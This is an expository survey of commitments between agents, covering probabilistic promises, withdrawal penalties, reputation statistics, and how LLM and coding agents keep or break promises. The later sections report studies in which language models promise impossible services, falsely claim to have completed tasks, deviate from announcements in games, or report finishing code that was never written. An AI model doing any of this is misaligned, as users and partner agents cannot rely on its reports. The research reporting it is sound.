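A provider that promises a door will be open with probability 0.9 will sometimes fail to open it, or may find something better to do partway through. Xuan and Lesser give three reasons a commitment is uncertain. First, tasks may fail or finish late. Second, the provider's beliefs or aims may change, and it may then withdraw for reasons unrelated to the promised task. Third, the provider only partly knows how much the recipient needs the commitment, so it may drop one that matters a great deal or work hard at one that is nearly useless.

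The remedy is to let the agents keep communicating after they make a commitment. Besides messages for requesting, offering and amending a commitment, they have separate messages for withdrawing one, reporting that the task has failed, and updating the commitment's odds or its value to either side. These messages let the recipient tell a failed task from a change of mind, which it couldn't do from the locked door alone.

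Xuan and Lesser simulated two agents, A and B, on one small problem. When A announced only the expected quality and finishing time of its task, the pair's average total quality was 5.62. When the agents also stated the uncertainty and planned for failures, it was 6.16. When they could also negotiate, using estimates of what each would gain or lose, it was 7.13. A's original commitment was useless because it left B too little time before B's deadline. By negotiating, the agents settled on a different task, and A gave up some of its own quality so that B could gain more. More of the improvement came from replacing the bad commitment than from preparing for failures.

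### Rules for dropping a goal

Logical accounts of commitment use rules to handle failure. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, specify how committed an agent is by the conditions under which it may drop a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, extended the idea to teams, whose members must be aware of and care about the state of the group's effort. If one member privately discovers that the shared goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant, it still has to make sure that the others know.

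*Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts a convoy with ordinary traffic, where a driver may turn off without telling anyone. A driver who has to leave a convoy should warn the others, who might otherwise wait for her or follow her the wrong way.

*Commitments and conventions* (Jennings, 1993) uses "convention" for the means by which agents monitor their commitments as circumstances change, and argues that commitments and conventions together are the foundation of coordination. A common convention is that an agent that can't keep a commitment must tell the agents that depend on it.

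How much such a message is worth depends on when it arrives. The traveller in the previous section could take a safe route worth 6 or rely on a door worth 10 if it opened. When she had to choose in advance, the best promise was 0.96, and the pair expected 12.8. Suppose she can wait for one step without loss. The provider tries the door once and reports the result. If the door is open, she goes through. If it isn't, she takes the safe route and lets the provider go back to work. The provider then earns 4, and the pair can expect

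$$4 + 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 6 = 13.2$$

If she has already set out for the door, the same message comes too late and the pair get only 4 + 8 = 12.

Under a convention, the recipient learns that a commitment has ended, but not how likely this was to happen. The conditions for dropping a goal can also be loose. Durfee and Singh ask whether an agent that may drop a goal "not worth pursuing" should be free to abandon its partners for a goal that is only slightly better. An agent could follow such a rule exactly, inform everybody promptly, and still be of little use to anyone planning ahead.

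### Debtors and creditors

In Munindar Singh's account, the provider is the debtor and the recipient is the creditor. Singh, in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* (2008), writes a commitment with a condition and a result. A bookshop's offer to deliver a book if the customer pays is then

$$C_{\text{shop, customer}}(\text{payment},\ \text{delivery})$$

A promise without conditions is the special case in which the condition is always true. The commitment can go through the following events:

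| Event | In the book purchase |
|---|---|
| Create | The shop makes the offer |
| Detach | The customer pays, so the shop now owes her the book outright |
| Discharge | The shop delivers the book |
| Violate | The customer has paid, but the shop fails to deliver |
| Cancel | The shop withdraws its promise |
| Release | The customer changes her mind and frees the shop from its promise |
| Delegate | The shop passes the order to another shop, which becomes the debtor |
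| Assign | The customer passes her claim to a friend, who becomes the creditor |

The shop may also deliver before the customer pays. This discharges the shop's commitment, and only the customer's promise to pay, if she made one, remains open.

Singh gives rules for reasoning about conditions. If a pharmacy promises medicine to a customer who pays and shows a prescription, then once she has shown the prescription, she only has to pay for the pharmacy to owe her the medicine. If a merchant promises goods and also promises warranty papers, the merchant has promised both. These inferences need extra assumptions for promises about the future, because "and" in this logic means "at the same time". If the merchant promises each item with probability 0.9, the customer can count on getting both only with probability 0.8, since the two failures may happen on different occasions.

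An agent complies with a protocol if it eventually discharges every detached commitment of which it is the debtor. Anyone who can see the payment and the delivery can check this. Singh gives the example of a trustworthy friend who promises a lift to the airport and then forgets or has a personal emergency. The friend has violated the commitment, perhaps with a good excuse, and an observer can tell this without knowing what the friend believed or intended.

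In *Commitment-Based Multiagent Decision Making*, Avali and Huhns formally define the creation of a commitment partly by the agents' mental states. Both agents believe that the debtor will eventually satisfy the commitment, and the debtor intends to do so. This definition doesn't fit Singh's example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats, because the airline is committed to every ticket holder but can't intend to board them all.

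The airline could state its position more exactly with a probability. If each passenger turns up independently with probability 0.8, about 96 turn up on average, and more than 99% of those get a seat. A passenger with a connecting flight would find this figure more useful than a commitment the airline may have to break.

Singh lets a debtor cancel at will, as long as the organisation in which the agents interact can impose consequences. An online marketplace might excuse a merchant who refunds the customer after a tsunami destroys their factory, but penalise one who cancels to sell at a higher price. The customer then knows which cancellations she can complain about, but not how often merchants cancel. In Avali and Huhns's model, each agent finds out that the other has satisfied or cancelled a commitment, but not why, so the marketplace would have to investigate before it could tell whether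 a merchant cancelled because of a tsunami or to get a better price.

### Paying to withdraw

If agents agree on a penalty in advance, no one has to judge excuses. In levelled commitment contracts, which Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser developed for self-interested agents, an agent may withdraw from a commitment by paying a set amount. According to Durfee and Singh, the penalty allows for uncertainty while discouraging agents from withdrawing lightly.

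Suppose a contract is worth 4 to the provider and the penalty is 3. Before starting work, the provider receives one outside offer $X$, which is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 10, and it can't do both jobs. It withdraws if the offer minus the penalty is worth more than the contract:

$$\Pr(X - 3 > 4) = \Pr(X > 7) = 0.3$$

The recipient can't calculate this probability from the contract. Under the same penalty, the same provider would withdraw with probability 0.65 if offers ranged up to 20, but would never withdraw if no offer exceeded 7. The recipient would have to know the range of offers, the value of the contract to the provider, and the chance that the work itself fails. Durfee and Singh object to penalties because the recipient generally lacks such knowledge of the provider's internal workings.

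The size of the penalty also determines whether withdrawals help the pair. Suppose a completed contract is worth 5 to the recipient, who otherwise gets only the penalty:

| Penalty | Provider withdraws for offers above | Probability of withdrawal | Provider expects | Recipient expects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.6 | 5.80 | 2.00 | 7.80 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.3 | 4.45 | 4.40 | 8.85 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.1 | 4.05 | 5.00 | 9.05 |
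| 6 | never | 0 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 9.00 |

With a penalty of 3, the pair do worse than if the provider could never withdraw, because the provider leaves a contract worth 9 to the two of them for offers worth between 7 and 9. A penalty of 5 gives the highest total because it equals the recipient's loss. The provider then withdraws exactly when it would lose more by staying than the recipient would gain, which is also Xuan and Lesser's rule for cancelling.

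The agents have to know how much the recipient needs the contract to set the penalty correctly, and a selfish recipient has a reason to exaggerate. Claiming a loss of 5.5 would raise her expected reward slightly, to 5.025, at the provider's expense. If both sides may withdraw, each may also hold back in the hope that the other will withdraw first and pay the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser studied such strategic behaviour and found that levelled contracts can still make both parties better off than binding ones.

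A probabilistic commitment gives the recipient the probability that the provider will complete the contract, which a penalty does not. If the provider promises a probability of 0.9, it may withdraw only for the best 10% of offers, whatever their range. With offers up to 10, this gives the same withdrawal threshold as a penalty of 5.

The two arrangements give different results if the agents have misjudged the range of offers. If offers go up to 20, a provider bound to a probability of 0.9 has to refuse every offer up to 18, and the pair's combined expected payoff is 10.0. A provider with a penalty of 5 accepts anything above 9, and the combined expected payoff is 12.0. The penalty lets the provider respond better to new opportunities, as long as money can make up for the recipient's loss. A recipient who needs the work itself, and who has planned around a 0.9 chance of getting it, would get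 it only 45% of the time under the penalty.

### A single number or explicit obligations

Zhang and colleagues point out that a provider can use a probability to sum up conditions that are impractical to list or observe. Suppose a bookshop can deliver by Friday only if the publisher has the book, the van starts and no urgent order comes in, and these conditions hold independently with probabilities 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98. If the shop promises delivery with probability 0.92, the customer can decide whether to order a second copy elsewhere without knowing the conditions or their individual probabilities.

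Conditions can also make a promise worthless. Durfee and Singh give the example of an agent that commits to its part of a joint goal on condition that no better goal comes up. Munindar Singh's rules exclude empty promises such as "if the light is on, the light will be on", where the condition already guarantees the result. They allow Durfee and Singh's example, because the absence of a better goal doesn't logically guarantee that the agent will do its part. If the agent had to state how likely it was to do its part, it would need to account for the cases in which it expects to drop the goal, and the recipient could tell from a low probability not to rely on the promise.

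The argument for explicit obligations is that other agents can check whether they are kept. Singh warns against writing a debtor's internal policies into its commitments. If a merchant promised to send a customer the oldest cello string in stock, the customer couldn't tell whether it had done so, and the merchant would have to track the age of every string. Probabilistic commitments are also hard to check, because they constrain a policy that the recipient can't see. In the locked door example, no single visit can show whether the provider is keeping its promise.

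In one case from Singh's own essay, following the right procedure matters more than the result. A paramedic nurse who gives the standard medication to a patient with apparent heart failure has acted correctly even if the patient dies, much as the surgeon keeps her promise even if the operation fails. But a witness can see the nurse give the injection and check it against a published procedure, whereas the provider's policy is private and may include a coin toss.

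Agents can state explicit conditions for what both sides can observe and use a probability to cover the rest. For example, a seller might promise, "If you pay by noon, the book will arrive by Friday with probability at least 0.92." The customer can prove that she paid, so only the probability of 0.92 is hard to check. A marketplace could still require a refund whenever the book is late.

### Following a commitment as it unfolds

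Agents in the Coordinators programme exchanged updates. Durfee and Singh describe this as a more short-sighted but more tractable version of Xuan and Lesser's approach, in which agents prepare for such updates beforehand. Xuan and Lesser warn that when time is short, it's often too late to make a new plan after a failure. An update helps the traveller only if she has kept the safe route available.

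The recipient also can't tell from an update whether the provider has broken its promise. If the first try at the locked door fails, a provider that is keeping its promise of 0.9 reports a new probability of 0.5. If it then tosses its coin and has to go back to work, it reports 0. A provider that has lost interest also reports 0. The recipient should take the safe route in either case, but she would want to treat the two providers differently next time.

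The recipient may learn more by watching what the provider does. Ramon Pereira, Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi (2017) developed a method that infers whether an agent has abandoned a commitment by looking for observed steps that don't fit an efficient plan for reaching the promised condition. This can warn the recipient before the deadline, even if the provider sends no message.

At the door, the provider's optimal policy always tries at step one. If the recipient sees it working at that step, it isn't following that policy. If it works at step two after a failed try, the evidence is much weaker, because a provider that keeps its promise does so 37.5% of the time. Suppose the recipient thought beforehand that one provider in ten always gives up after a failure and that the rest follow the optimal policy. After seeing the provider work at step two, she should raise the probability that it is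 one of those that always give up to only

$$\frac{0.1 \times 1}{0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.375} \approx 0.23$$

To do the calculation, the recipient must know what a provider that keeps its promise would do, which is the kind of detail a commitment was supposed to spare her. The provider may also have a legitimate reason for a detour. It may have gone to fetch a better tool, or learned something and switched to a new plan that is just as likely to succeed.

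Designers can look for some problems before the agents start. In model checking, a program examines the states that a formal model of a system can reach and tests whether a stated property holds. Akın Günay, Yang Liu and Jie Zhang (2016) applied a probabilistic version to commitment protocols, which lets a designer calculate how likely agents are to fulfil or violate their commitments. In the book purchase, the designer might discover that the customer can pay after the shop has cancelled but before she hears about it. The results depend on the model of each agent's behaviour. If the designer assumes that the shop cancels 1% of orders and it actually cancels 10%, even an exact calculation will give the wrong probabilities.

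Zhang and colleagues distinguish this research on how a commitment's status changes from their own, which concerns how a provider pursues a commitment once agents have agreed on it. The methods can be used together, since a provider that has promised a result with probability 0.9 can still send updates and let others observe its actions while it plans to keep that promise.

### Judging a provider's record

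A recipient that can observe only results has to judge the provider over many promises, because one failure of a 0.9 promise is weak evidence. A provider that keeps the promise exactly fails 10% of the time, and one that always goes back to work after a failed first try fails 20% of the time. A single failure therefore only doubles the odds that the provider is the second kind.

Suppose the provider has made 20 independent promises and kept each at exactly 0.9. The number of failures $F$ then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of five or more is

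$$\Pr(F \ge 5) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.04$$

Five failures are therefore good grounds for suspicion. Such a run is even less likely if the provider delivers more than it promised. The probability that the provider is honest also depends on how common unreliable providers are, so 0.04 is not that probability.

A provider with fewer than five failures may still be unreliable, since one that delivers with a probability of only 0.8 passes this test 63% of the time. The recipient would need roughly 100 promises to catch such a provider 90% of the time while wrongly accusing a reliable one at most about 5% of the time. Few pairs of agents make that many comparable promises, but a marketplace could pool the records of many customers.

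The recipient also has to record every promise, successful or not, and choose the threshold beforehand. If she tests 50 providers that all deliver exactly 0.9, she should expect to accuse about two of them. If she checks again after every new promise and stops at the first suspicious result, her rate of false accusations will rise above 4%.

The promises must also be independent. One storm may cause five late deliveries in a week, which is closer to one piece of bad luck than to five. Uncertainty about the provider's model can also link failures. If a provider tries the lock that is equally likely to be loose or stiff twice a day, it can promise an average success probability of 0.855 for each of 20 days. If the lock turns out to be stiff, the true probability is 0.75 every day, so the provider can expect five failures even if it follows the promised policy throughout. It should correct its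 later promises as it learns about the lock, but a recipient who holds it to the original 20 may wrongly conclude that it cheated.

A good record can also mislead, because a count of failures gives all promises the same weight. A provider might keep nearly all of its many easy promises but abandon the few that matter most to the recipient. *Promises Kept, Promises Broken*, a paper on measuring fulfilment, offers a more flexible score that takes timing into account and lets agents adjust the measure to their own preferences, so a recipient could give more weight to the promises that mattered to her. Kalia, Zhang and Singh (2013), in *Trustworthy Decision Making via Commitments*, also base trust on commitments, because commitments provide a standard for judging an agent, which the strength of a friendship or the number of messages exchanged does not.

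A provider with an inaccurate model can fail far too often while following its policy exactly, so even a convincing pattern of failures doesn't show that it acted in bad faith. Whatever the cause, the recipient needs to assume a lower probability that the provider will keep its commitment when she makes her next plan. She needs to know how the provider made its decisions to judge whether to blame it or help it correct its model.

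Durfee and Singh compare this to disputes in medicine, where an unbiased expert reviews a doctor's decisions step by step. They suggest that a certifying body could examine and approve an agent's decision-making in the same way. With the provider's model and policy, the body could calculate whether the policy reaches the promised probability, without waiting to see how 100 promises turn out. It would still have to test the model against the real door and check that the provider runs the approved policy when nobody is inspecting it.

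## Using commitments with learned and language-model agents

A certifying body could inspect the provider at the locked door because that provider plans with an explicit model, but many newer agents don't. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, and its policy is a neural network with no list of states or transition probabilities. A language-model agent is a text-generating model that runs in a loop and can call tools such as a file editor or a calendar. It makes promises in ordinary sentences, often without a time or a probability, and nothing guarantees that its later actions will match what it wrote.

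Designers can't add a commitment constraint to a linear program for a learned or language-model agent, but they can still use the three parts of a commitment. They need a condition that a program can check, a deadline, and a record of how often the agent has met the condition in similar runs. Any restriction on the agent has to come from its training or from the software around it, which might reject an edit that would break the commitment.

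### Promises an agent can't keep

A provider with an MDP checks whether a promise is feasible by calculating its highest probability of success. For a chatbot, a much cruder check catches many bad promises. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, give the example of a chatbot that promises to remind a user of something tomorrow, although it runs only when the user writes to it. Anyone who knows the chatbot's tools can tell at once that the promise's highest probability of success is 0.

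The researchers sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar services to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, they failed in 45.9% of their responses, promising something impossible in 37.2% and claiming to have done something they hadn't in 8.7%. The automatic checker sometimes counted honest answers as failures, but allowing for this, the failure rate was still at least 31.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its responses, mostly because it declined or explained how users could get the result themselves. It was also the judge, so it graded its own responses.

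A scheduling tool makes the reminder feasible, but the model still has to use it. The open models made 7.6% of their feasible promises without calling the tool, and GPT-6.1 Sol made 1.2% of its promises this way. Telling the open models plainly what they could do between messages reduced their failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones reduced failures in both cases, although rewriting makes the reply honest without setting the reminder.

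### Measuring the probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one, but the answers are unreliable. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a success rate of 77% but succeeded at 22% of their tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports overconfidence with all three ways of asking that it compares. The answers still helped to rank tasks by risk, so a designer can use them after correcting them against past results. If an agent succeeded in 30% of the runs where it reported 0.8, the designer should treat its next report of 0.8 as 0.3.

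Researchers can also train an agent to make better predictions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that uses the success or failure of whole tasks to train the confidence an agent reports at each step. This confidence resembles the probability $p_t$ that a provider calculates when it replans, but is only a forecast.

The recipient may misuse even an accurate probability. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) found that language models treated prior probabilities almost as facts in tests on navigation and object handling. A recipient that treats a probability of 0.9 as certainty may not prepare a backup. Designers can reduce this risk by having ordinary code compare the expected results of each plan, so that the model only has to carry out the chosen one.

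### Information and credibility

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for the field, distinguishes two reasons why agents fail to cooperate. They may lack information, or they may be unable to make credible threats and promises. A commitment can help with each problem in a different way.

The robot at the gate shares the person's goal, so she can decide whether to wait from its probability of success alone. If the robot maximized only its own reward, it would never flick the switch, and she would have no reason to wait, however much she knew about the robot. A promise from the robot would help her only if something made the robot keep it.

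*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* describes two kinds of commitment device, those that restrict what an agent can do and those that penalise it for breaking a commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that an agent could use such devices to shift burdens onto others, or could bind itself to a generous policy that others then exploit. As an example from outside AI, it cites Red Lobster, a restaurant chain whose bankruptcy commentators have blamed on its offer of unlimited shrimp.

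Researchers need to keep the two problems apart when they interpret experiments. A model may be a reliable teammate even if it breaks promises in games that reward doing so, and good teamwork does not show that it will keep a promise when keeping it puts it at a disadvantage.

### Promises in games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-shot games with three to five players. Each model learned what it and the other players had announced, then chose its action in private, with no penalty for departing from its announcement. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios.

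The researchers assigned the announcements, so this figure doesn't measure how often models break promises they chose to make. They covered every possible combination, including announcements a sensible player would avoid. In one game, for example, a bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half of the players go. If everyone has announced that they will go, a player who stays at home can gain without hurting the group. The 56.6% includes such departures as well as selfish ones. Shi and colleagues argue that models that depart from assigned announcements would probably also depart from their own, but the experiment doesn't test this.

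In *When Agents Lie*, another 2026 paper, Shi and colleagues separated each agent's private plan from its announcement and its action. Three models played six games for ten rounds. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the departures from announcements were already in the agent's private plan. The same model could be completely honest in one game and depart from nearly every announcement in another, so a single reliability score for a model would be misleading. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk, and the resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

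Stronger mechanisms can increase cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language models in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do better if they all cooperate. Without any mechanism, recent models mostly failed to cooperate, though the older GPT-4o cooperated more. The study then tested repeated play, public reputations, mediators that act for the agents, and binding contracts. Contracts and mediators worked best across more than 50,000 interactions among six models, and the paper reports that they recovered most of the possible collective benefit.

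### Contracts that change the rewards

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies contracts between reinforcement learning agents. The agents play a Markov game, which is like an MDP but has several agents, each with its own reward. Before they act, the agents can agree to binding transfers of reward that depend on what happens in the game.

For example, suppose two agents share a river. Cleaning it costs an agent 3 and gives each of them a benefit of 2. If both clean, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. But whatever the other does, each agent is better off by 1 if it doesn't clean, so both leave the river dirty and get 0. Now suppose they sign a contract under which an agent that doesn't clean pays the other 2:

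| | Other agent cleans | Other agent doesn't clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no contract | 1 | −1 |
| Don't clean, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Clean, with contract | 1 | 1 |
| Don't clean, with contract | 0 | 0 |

With the contract, cleaning is always better. Both agents expect 1 instead of 0, so both have a reason to sign.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If all agents can see the full state and can choose from a sufficiently rich set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its own strategy at any point in the game. Learning agents may not reach an equilibrium, so the researchers also ran deep reinforcement learning on several social dilemmas and developed a training method, MOCA, to deal with practical problems in learning to use contracts. They report that it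 led to high total rewards.

An enforced contract gives an agent a reason to act, whereas a probabilistic commitment tells the recipient how likely a result is. Suppose one agent's cleaning machine works only with probability $q$, and the agent must pay 2 whenever its part of the river stays dirty. If it tries to clean, it spends 3, but it expects to gain $2q$ from a cleaner river and to save $2q$ in payments. It will try only if

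$$4q - 3 > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.75$$

The agent's part of the river will probably be clean if $q$ is 0.95, but if $q$ is 0.5, the agent will pay the 2 without trying to clean it. The other agent can't tell from the contract which to expect, as with the withdrawal penalties in the previous section. A contract also needs someone who can see whether the river is clean and enforce the payment.

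### Coding agents that share a goal

The clearest tests of language models as willing partners come from programming. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features that are compatible but usually affect the same code. Either one agent writes both, or two agents write one each in separate copies of the code. The two agents can exchange messages but can't see each other's work. The researchers then merge the copies and test both features.

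| Model | One agent writes both | Two agents write one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Splitting the work doesn't have to cause such a loss. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while the agents solved three out of ten.

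Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but didn't raise their success rate. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of merges had conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, so the merged program failed.

The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and attributed 32% of the failures to agents that didn't do what they had promised. One agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had finished, but the merged code contained no such check. Its partner had no way to see this before the merge. Another 42% of failures happened because an agent ignored what its partner had clearly said it was doing, and 26% came from poor communication. With only 50 runs, the true share of failures due to broken promises could be from about 21%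 to 46%. The 32% also isn't the rate at which agents break promises, because the researchers didn't count the promises that agents kept.

Newer models do better, but much depends on whether they can see each other's code. The developer ProKil (2026), in *docs*, a report on the benchmark's software, tested GPT-5.5 on 50 of the pairs. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, analysed GPT-5.5's results on all 652. They found 183 pairs with defective or ambiguous requirements. In one task, for example, the instructions named a parameter "compress" but the hidden tests used "compression". The table gives the success rates with and without these pairs:

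| Arrangement with GPT-5.5 | 50 pairs | All 652 pairs | Without the 183 faulty pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 48% | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two agents, messages only | 26% | – | – |
| Two agents, messages and shared code | 56% | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| A lead and a member, with a task list | 70% | 61.8% | 74.4% |

GPT-5.5 lost almost half of its success rate when two agents split the work and could only exchange messages, about the same loss as GPT-5. When the agents shared code, the loss on the full benchmark fell to five percentage points. A stronger model therefore didn't remove the problem, but letting agents check each other's work removed much of it. The result varies by model. Du and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 26 of 47 sound pairs alone and 13 as two peers.

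Small differences in these tests mean little. Adding a tool for formal requests to the lead-and-member team lowered its score from 35 pairs to 31, which may be chance. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) compared two arrangements on 100 tasks before the coordination tool had anything to share. Their results still differed on 26 tasks, and each arrangement did better on 13 of them.

Broken promises are only one cause of failure. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues sorted 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent systems into 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better base models wouldn't be enough without better organisation. The GPT-5.5 results fit this view, since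 the same model went from 26% to 56% on the same pairs when it could share code.

Benchmarks may also make conflicts more common than they are in ordinary work. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, tested 417 pairs of real changes to Django, a web framework. One of 834 runs failed because the two changes interfered. When the researchers built tasks in which one agent changed something the other relied on, 97% of runs failed in this way. A message describing the finished change fixed 82% of these failures. Neither failure rate shows how often unsupervised agents would interfere with each other, because the real changes had already passed human review, which may have removed many conflicts, and the other tasks were built to contain them.

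### A promised function

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a typical failure that a commitment could have prevented. One coding agent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The first combined test run had nine failures.

Suppose the first agent promises a function called `get_permissions`, and a second agent writes a reporting tool that uses it. The function's signature states its name, its inputs and the type of its result. The commitment has the usual three parts:

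- **Condition:** The shared code contains `get_permissions(path: str) -> str`, and the function returns "755" for a test file with those permissions.
- **Time:** 30 minutes after both agents start.
- **Probability:** At least 0.8.

The test file matters because "rwxr-xr-x" is also text and describes the same permissions. A function that returned it would match the signature but break the second agent's tool.

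The probability comes from logs. Suppose the same model, with the same tools, has made 60 promises about similar functions and met the condition on time in 54 of them. The designer must count every run in which the agent made such a promise, including those where it crashed. The observed rate is $\hat{p} = 0.9$. The Wilson interval, which Khatua and colleagues also use, gives a 95% range for the true rate:

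$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,\; n = 60$$

The range is 0.80 to 0.95, so the designer lets the agent promise 0.8.

The second agent can write its own version of the function and finish in 50 minutes. Or it can rely on the promise and test the condition at minute 30. It then finishes in 40 minutes if the function is ready, and in 65 if it has to write a replacement. If it relies on the promise, its expected time is

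$$40p + 65(1-p) = 65 - 25p$$

This is less than 50 if $p$ is above 0.6. With a probability of 0.8, the second agent expects to finish in 45 minutes, so it should rely on the promise and keep the replacement as its fallback.

The size and source of the record both matter. If the first agent had kept 9 of only 10 promises, the range would be 0.596 to 0.98. The lower end is just below 0.6, so a cautious designer would have the second agent write its own function. An agent's own estimate could be much less accurate than a record. Kaddour and colleagues tested agents that predicted a success probability of 0.77 but succeeded 22% of the time. If the second agent relied on such a prediction, it would expect to finish in about 46 minutes but would take 59.5 on average.

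The second agent can also use the logs to update its estimate partway through. Suppose the first agent had a draft of the function by minute 15 in 40 of the 60 runs, and kept its promise in 39 of those. It kept its promise in 15 of the other 20 runs, so if there is no draft at minute 15, the estimate falls to 0.75, with a range of 0.53 to 0.89. If the second agent would finish in 55 minutes by switching to its own function now, it should keep waiting as long as the probability is above 0.4, as it is here.

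These calculations assume that the new run resembles the old ones and that the old runs are independent. Sixty attempts at one function would be weak evidence about another. A change of model or settings can also make the old runs useless as evidence. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini agents coordinated in 26 of 49 runs in one laboratory but in 7 of 28 when another laboratory repeated the experiment.

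So far, the probability is only a forecast based on past behaviour, but the software that runs the agents can also restrict what they do. *AECP* (2026) proposes a method in which the first agent declares its function's signature at the start, and the software creates a stub, an empty function with that signature. Other agents can immediately write code that calls the stub. A checker later looks for a changed signature or an unfilled stub. This makes the signature much less uncertain, so the promised probability mostly concerns whether the function works by minute 30.

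The second agent also needs the function to stay the same until the two pieces of work are merged. This is a maintenance commitment. The software can enforce it by refusing changes to the function's signature, or it can require the second agent to review them first.

Vague warnings are a poor substitute for exact commitments. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which one agent renamed an invoice field and changed its unit from dollars to cents while another agent worked from the old definition. With no warning, or with a late and general one, the combined code never passed. Results improved only when both agents received the exact new definition in advance. When the researchers assigned each of five agents its own files, the agents kept to them in every run.

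### What researchers have tested

Experiments with language-model agents support using exact conditions that a partner can check. They also show that designers should measure an agent's reliability rather than ask the agent how reliable it is. Du and colleagues come closest to testing a restriction on the provider's behaviour. New agents got 25.4% of the required behaviour right without a team's working rules, 34.6% when they received the rules as text, and 41.2% when software also enforced them. But these were general rules, such as having changes to shared interfaces reviewed, and none specified a probability of success.

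None of these studies gave a recipient a condition, a deadline and a measured probability, and then checked whether the team did better than with an ordinary promise. They also didn't test the rule for changing plans, the recipient's guesses about timing, or the method of choosing a commitment from the provider's breakpoints. Comparing such a commitment with an ordinary promise would take many more runs than most of these experiments had. Researchers would need about 356 independent tasks for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level.
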